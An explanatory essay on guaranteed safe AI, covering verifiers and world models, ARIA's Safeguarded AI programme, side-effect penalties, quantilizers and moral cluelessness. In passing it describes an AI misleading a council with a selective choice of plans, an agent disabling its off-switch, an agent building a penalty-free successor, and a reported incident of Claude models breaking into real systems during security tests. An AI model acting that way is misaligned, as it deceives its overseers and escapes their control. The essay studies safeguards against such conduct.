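A plan that would affect a country for decades needs a much better forecast. A simulation of the country would include weather and other chaotic systems, the AI itself, and perhaps other AIs just as capable. The AI could not reproduce all these AIs' calculations faster than they happen without far more computing power than they use. It could use a coarser model, as people do when they plan holidays without simulating their own brains, but then someone has to know that the model keeps whatever matters to the choice.

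Ten simulated years of a country would contain far more than anyone could watch or read, so the AI would also have to choose what to show people. Suppose a city asks an AI for ways to cut the cost of its water supply. The AI simulates the next 20 years under 10,000 plans and shows the council the three cheapest. Ten of the plans save a lot of money by skipping maintenance, which will cause a sewage leak in year 25, after the simulation ends. Those ten are likely to be among the cheapest, so all three plans the council sees may have this defect. This could happen even with an honest AI, and a dishonest one could do worse, for example by showing its favourite plan beside two terrible ones.

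Finally, people have to judge what they see. The council may not notice that residents in one simulated future look content only because nobody tells them what is in their water. If the people who choose would not suffer from a mistake, they may also accept risks that those affected would refuse.

If the council mainly wants to avoid a sewage leak, it can ask the AI to show that a leak is very unlikely under a given plan, whatever else happens. The AI wouldn't have to predict the whole future to show this.

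### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with this kind of guarantee, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification states mathematically which of the AI's effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or one of its plans, against the specification and the world model. It produces either a proof or an upper limit on the chance that the AI will break the specification.

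For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's own parts, the roads, the weather and how other drivers might behave. The specification could be a ranked set of rules, with avoiding a collision above staying in lane. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking more.

The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where possible, overestimate danger.

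Testing alone gives weaker assurance. If a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. To be 95 per cent confident of this, testers would need about three million failure-free miles. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

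### A bound instead of a forecast

Suppose a verifier proves that a delivery drone has at most a one-in-a-million chance of hurting someone in any one step of its flight. Over 10,000 steps, the chance that it hurts anyone is at most

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

or one in a hundred. Adding the chances works even if the steps affect one another, because any overlap between the bad cases only makes the true total smaller. The bound does not depend on predicting where the drone will be at step 6,000.

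Some proofs cover an unlimited number of steps. Suppose an AI manages a hospital's emergency fund, which now holds £10,000. Under the AI's policy, the fund gains £1,000 each week with probability 0.8 and loses £1,000 with probability 0.2. The verifier gives a fund of k thousand pounds a danger score of (1/4)ᵏ, so an empty fund has a score of 1. Next week's score is, on average,

0.8 × (1/4)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.2 × (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ = (0.2 + 0.8) × (1/4)ᵏ = (1/4)ᵏ

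The average score therefore never rises. It starts at (1/4)¹⁰, which is about one in a million. Every case in which the fund runs out has a score of 1, so if the chance of ever running out were greater than (1/4)¹⁰, those cases alone would push the average above its starting value. The chance of ever running out is therefore at most about one in a million, even though the verifier looked only one week ahead and cannot predict how much money the fund will hold next year.

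Mathematicians call a score that never rises on average a supermartingale. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann includes such scores among the certificates she wants AI systems to produce. As with proofs, finding a suitable score can be much harder than checking it.

People are harder to model than a fund. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible human actions, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Suppose a warehouse robot can stop within one second, travelling less than a metre, and people in the warehouse move at no more than 2 metres per second. If the robot starts to brake whenever someone comes within 3 metres, it will stop before anyone can reach it. The proof doesn't require a theory of why people walk where they do or a simulation of their minds. However, the robot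 may hardly move in a crowded corridor.

### What ARIA has built

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the UK government. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs.

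The plan has changed a great deal. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the project was meant to develop. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

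ARIA has funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, including how to combine different kinds of uncertainty in one model. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, researchers are still building and testing the open-source toolkit. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The software company Galois is developing Metron, a set of tests of how well AI can reason formally about code. ARIA's account of the programme so far does not include an AI running a physical process under the kind of guarantee it first had in mind.

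Software is a sensible place to start because a program is already a formal object. Between 2012 and 2017, a US military programme produced verified flight-control software for a helicopter, and expert attackers could not break into it. But verification has been slow. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person each year.

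AI is making formal verification faster. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026, a team used AI to translate zlib, a very common compression program, into the proof language Lean, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

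That is a useful guarantee, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Someone who wanted smaller files would need another specification that requires them. As AI takes over the search for proofs, more of the risk lies in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to get right.

### The gap between the model and the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a proof is about a model, and nobody can prove that the model matches the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to look for design errors in a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Their analysis could show that the design handled every permitted input correctly, but not that the parachute would open, or even that the computer's own circuits would keep working.

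A small error in a model can make the calculated risk far too low. If the hospital fund loses money with probability 0.3 each week instead of 0.2, its chance of running out is about 1 in 4,800, more than 200 times what the verifier calculated. The proof is still valid, but it assumed the probability was 0.2.

The gap is much wider in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro, who also worked on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested in 2023 that machines for making DNA could be designed to run only when given a proof of safety. To prove that a new DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, a verifier would need a model of what the sequence might do in a human body. In 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes of a very simple bacterium's life. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says the proposal would require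 something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

The proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the values stored in neighbouring rows, which a proof about the software alone does not cover. People can also set up equipment wrongly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the models' internet access to a misconfigured test environment.

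Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. Their main answer is to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the drone, suppose ε is one in 100,000. The model then has about a 90 per cent chance of staying right for all 10,000 steps. The drone's risk of hurting someone is at most about 10.5 per cent, and only one percentage point of that comes from the model's own prediction. Making the proof stricter would hardly help, so the designers should work on the model. But ε is hard to know, since people often doubt a model because nobody knows how it might fail.

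A cautious model avoids some of this difficulty by using a range of probabilities. If the hospital knows only that the weekly chance of a loss is between 0.1 and 0.3, the verifier can assume 0.3. To keep the chance of running out below one in a million, the fund must then start with £17,000 instead of £10,000. The hospital needs the extra £7,000 because it doesn't know the probability more exactly. If the range is very wide, no affordable plan will pass.

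Designers can also prove narrower properties, such as that a DNA synthesis machine will refuse sequences on a list of known pathogens. This does not require a model of the human body, because the machine only has to compare strings of letters. The check would block some of the easiest routes to a dangerous virus, but it would not stop someone making a new one. Other candidates for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working after a set time.

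The remaining safeguard is to keep checking the model while the system runs. The hospital expects the fund to lose money in about 10 of its first 50 weeks. If it loses money in 20, a monitor should reject the model, because a result that bad would have less than a one in a thousand chance of happening if the model were right. The AI would then switch to a simpler backup policy, such as freezing all spending except on emergencies. A monitor cannot help if the first sign of trouble is a flood that empties the fund in a week. The backup needs its own proof, ideally one with fewer assumptions.

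Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a good reason to write models down, but it does not make the assumptions any safer. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because damaging something usually takes less knowledge than protecting it. Someone can poison a lake without being able to prove that any plan for the lake is harmless. An agent that keeps observing the results of its actions and correcting them can also do a lot without an accurate long-range model. And people would still have to obtain the AI's model in a form they could check, perhaps by extracting it from the AI's choices.

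The objection therefore rules out proving that a general-purpose AI will never hurt anyone. Guarantees about a firewall or a robot's braking distance hold up fairly well against it, because engineers can measure most of what those proofs assume. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such guarantees either, since engineers can design a system to be verifiable.

### Penalising side effects

A specification covers only the harms its designers thought of. Some researchers have tried to make an agent avoid side effects in general by penalising it for changing the world more than its task requires.

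In 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty based on **relative reachability**. It compares the agent's present situation with a baseline, such as the situation if the agent had done nothing. For every possible state s, let R(x, s) be a number from 0 to 1 that says how easily the agent could get from x to s, with 0 for states it can never reach. The penalty is

average over all s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

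The agent receives a penalty for losing access to states it could have reached from the baseline, but not for gaining access to new ones.

The garden robot's model left out a hedgehog's nest. If we add the nest, and the robot can be in any of ten places with the nest either intact or crushed, the model has 20 states. For simplicity, we set R to 1 for every state the robot can reach. If the robot crushes the nest, it can never get back to the ten states with the nest intact, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. Crossing the lawn earned 0.6 points and taking the path earned 0.5, so the robot takes the path if the designers multiply the penalty by anything above 0.2.

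The designers did not have to specify that nests matter, but this version of the penalty treats all permanent changes alike. If the model also records whether a certain twig is whole, snapping the twig adds 0.5 to the penalty too. Crushing the nest after that adds only 0.25, because half the states are already unreachable. To penalize crushing nests more than snapping twigs, the designers have to give some states more weight, so they again have to specify what matters.

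The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the robot compares the world with how it was at the start, it has a reason to prevent any permanent change, including changes other people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and an agent with this baseline may take the sushi away.

If the robot instead compares the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted, it may undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can afterwards bring the world closer to that outcome by putting the vase back on the belt.

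Krakovna and colleagues got the best results by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. This baseline removes the reason for putting the vase back, but it can also remove good reasons for a robot to fix problems it caused. If a robot has left a door open and the wind is about to blow over a lamp, the lamp will break if the robot does nothing. The baseline therefore includes the broken lamp, and the robot isn't penalised for failing to close the door. Doing nothing is also dangerous for some machines, such as a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, which would soon leave the road.

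Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a related method, **attainable utility preservation**, in 2019. The designers give the agent several extra goals, which can be arbitrary. The agent does not pursue them, but it estimates how well it could achieve each one after a given action and after doing nothing. The action's penalty grows with the difference between the two estimates, whether the action raises or lowers the agent's ability to achieve the goal. Suppose an agent could expect 10 points on an extra goal if it did nothing, and 30 if it first disabled its off-switch, because nobody could then interrupt it. The penalty for disabling the switch would be 20 points, before scaling. Relative reachability would not penalise this, since the agent loses no options.

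In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested the method in SafeLife, a video game in which patterns of cells grow and collapse when disturbed. With only one randomly generated extra goal, the agent avoided many side effects and completed most of its tasks. SafeLife is far more complex than the earlier grid worlds, but it is still a game, and an agent can play it millions of times without harming anyone.

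Both penalties require less than a full forecast, since the agent has to estimate what would remain possible rather than what will happen. But it still needs a model that includes whatever it might damage. A self-improving agent may also get around the penalty. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could build a second agent that does not have the penalty, while keeping its own abilities much the same.

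### Quantilizers

An agent can also reduce its risk by searching less hard for the best plan. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the **quantilizer**, in 2016. Its designers choose a base distribution, a source of actions they consider fairly safe, such as the plans people would make for the same task. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well it expects them to achieve its goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction q.

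If q is 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random from the top 1 per cent of plans that people might make. An ordinary optimiser always picks the best plan it can find, however strange. The quantilizer picks a strange plan only if people would sometimes make it, and is at most 100 times as likely to pick it as they are.

The limit on harm follows from this. Let B(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses a with a probability of at most B(a)/q, so its expected harm is at most

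sum over all a of h(a) × B(a)/q = c/q

where c is the expected harm under the base distribution. If disaster counts as 1 and anything else as 0, and people's plans lead to disaster one time in a million, then c is 0.000001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

The designers only need good reason to think that disastrous plans are rare in the base distribution, and past experience can sometimes provide it. This is much less demanding than predicting the consequences of each plan, since they don't need to know which plans are disastrous or why.

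The bound becomes useless when a task needs a very unusual plan. If only one human plan in a million would work, the quantilizer needs a q of about 0.000001 to find it reliably, and c/q is then 1. A quantilizer can therefore match a person's exceptionally good plans, but the bound gives no guarantee for plans that people would almost never think of.

Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. If the quantilizer makes 10,000 separate decisions, each with a risk of up to 0.0001, the limits add up to 1. The risk can grow faster when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose two actions are harmless separately but disastrous together, and people would take both one time in a million. Choosing each action separately with q = 0.01 can make the pair 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more likely, raising the risk to one in a hundred. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this multiplication,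 but the agent then has to compare complete plans in advance.

The base distribution may also stop being safe when a machine uses it. A person who sells some shares hardly affects the price, but a million copies of an AI selling the same stock in the same minute may cause a crash. The record of human sales would not show this risk.

A common way of using language models has a similar guarantee. If a program generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, any particular bad answer is at most 100 times more likely to appear than in a single attempt. Training a model to maximise the score lacks this protection, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that the usual penalty can fail. If the score is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount, a model can score extremely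 high while staying close to the original by the penalty's measure and being no more useful than the original.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested a penalty closer to the quantilizer's bound. The penalty grows sharply when a situation becomes many times more common than it was under the original policy. In simulations that included traffic control, a pandemic and insulin dosing, agents trained with this penalty generally did better by the designers' real goal than agents trained with the usual one. The researchers knew the real goal in these simulations and could measure the result. The tests support staying near a trusted policy, but they cannot show whether a particular policy deserves that trust.

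### Unknown consequences and good choices

Each of these methods leaves out most of what an action will cause. A proof about the drone covers injuries during 10,000 steps, but not effects on the grandchildren of the people who receive its parcels. Some philosophers have asked whether anyone can act well while ignorant of so much.

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman directed this question at consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. He described a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. This seems right, but suppose one of her distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. Ordinary actions can have effects on this scale too. A driver who takes the bridge instead of the ring road slightly delays other cars, which changes when some of their passengers get home and eventually which children they have. Those children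 will affect other people's lives for as long as there are people.

Lenman argued that the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so they give almost no evidence about which action has the best consequences overall. If rightness depends on the total, nobody ever has much idea what is right. He took this as a reason to doubt consequentialism, but not to stop caring about the people our actions visibly affect.

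Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that a person deciding what to do needs the expected value of each action, not its actual results. Suppose helping someone across the road does 1 unit of good that the helper can foresee. It may also lead, centuries later, to 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm. She has no reason to think one more likely than the other, and the same would be true if she walked on. The expected value of helping is then

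1 + 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 1

The unknown effects are still enormous, but they cancel out in the calculation, so she should help. Lenman had considered and rejected this answer, because rules that assign equal probabilities to unknown possibilities can give contradictory results depending on how the possibilities are divided. Greaves accepts that such rules fail in general, but thinks a limited version must be right in cases like this one, where for every way helping might cause distant harm, there is an equally plausible way not helping might cause it.

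Greaves thinks other cases are harder, and calls them cases of complex cluelessness. Her main example is a donation to a charity that prevents deaths from disease. Saving lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good for the people in it and that it would be bad for them. These arguments rest on different mechanisms, such as economic growth and pressure on resources, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

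Suppose the lives saved are worth 10 units, and the effect on population is worth 100 units if it is good and −100 if it is bad. If p is the probability that it is good, the donation's expected value is

10 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 90

At p = 0.4 this is −10, and at p = 0.6 it is 30. If the evidence does not favour any particular number between 0.4 and 0.6, it does not settle whether the donation does more good than harm. The donor could choose 0.5 and give the money, but her decision would then depend on a number she had no good reason to choose.

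More research may narrow the range, so a more knowledgeable agent would face fewer cases of this kind. A better estimate of one average effect could be enough to narrow it, so the agent wouldn't need to foresee every birth and death.

The cautious models in guaranteed safe AI also use ranges of probabilities, and a plan must be acceptable even in the worst case. Ammann gives the example of a limit on harm compared with doing nothing. Under a strict rule of this kind, the donation fails, because it might be 10 units worse than keeping the money. But if the donation happens automatically every month, the same rule forbids cancelling it, because cancelling might be 30 units worse than letting it continue. When neither option is clearly better, the rule favours whichever one counts as doing nothing.
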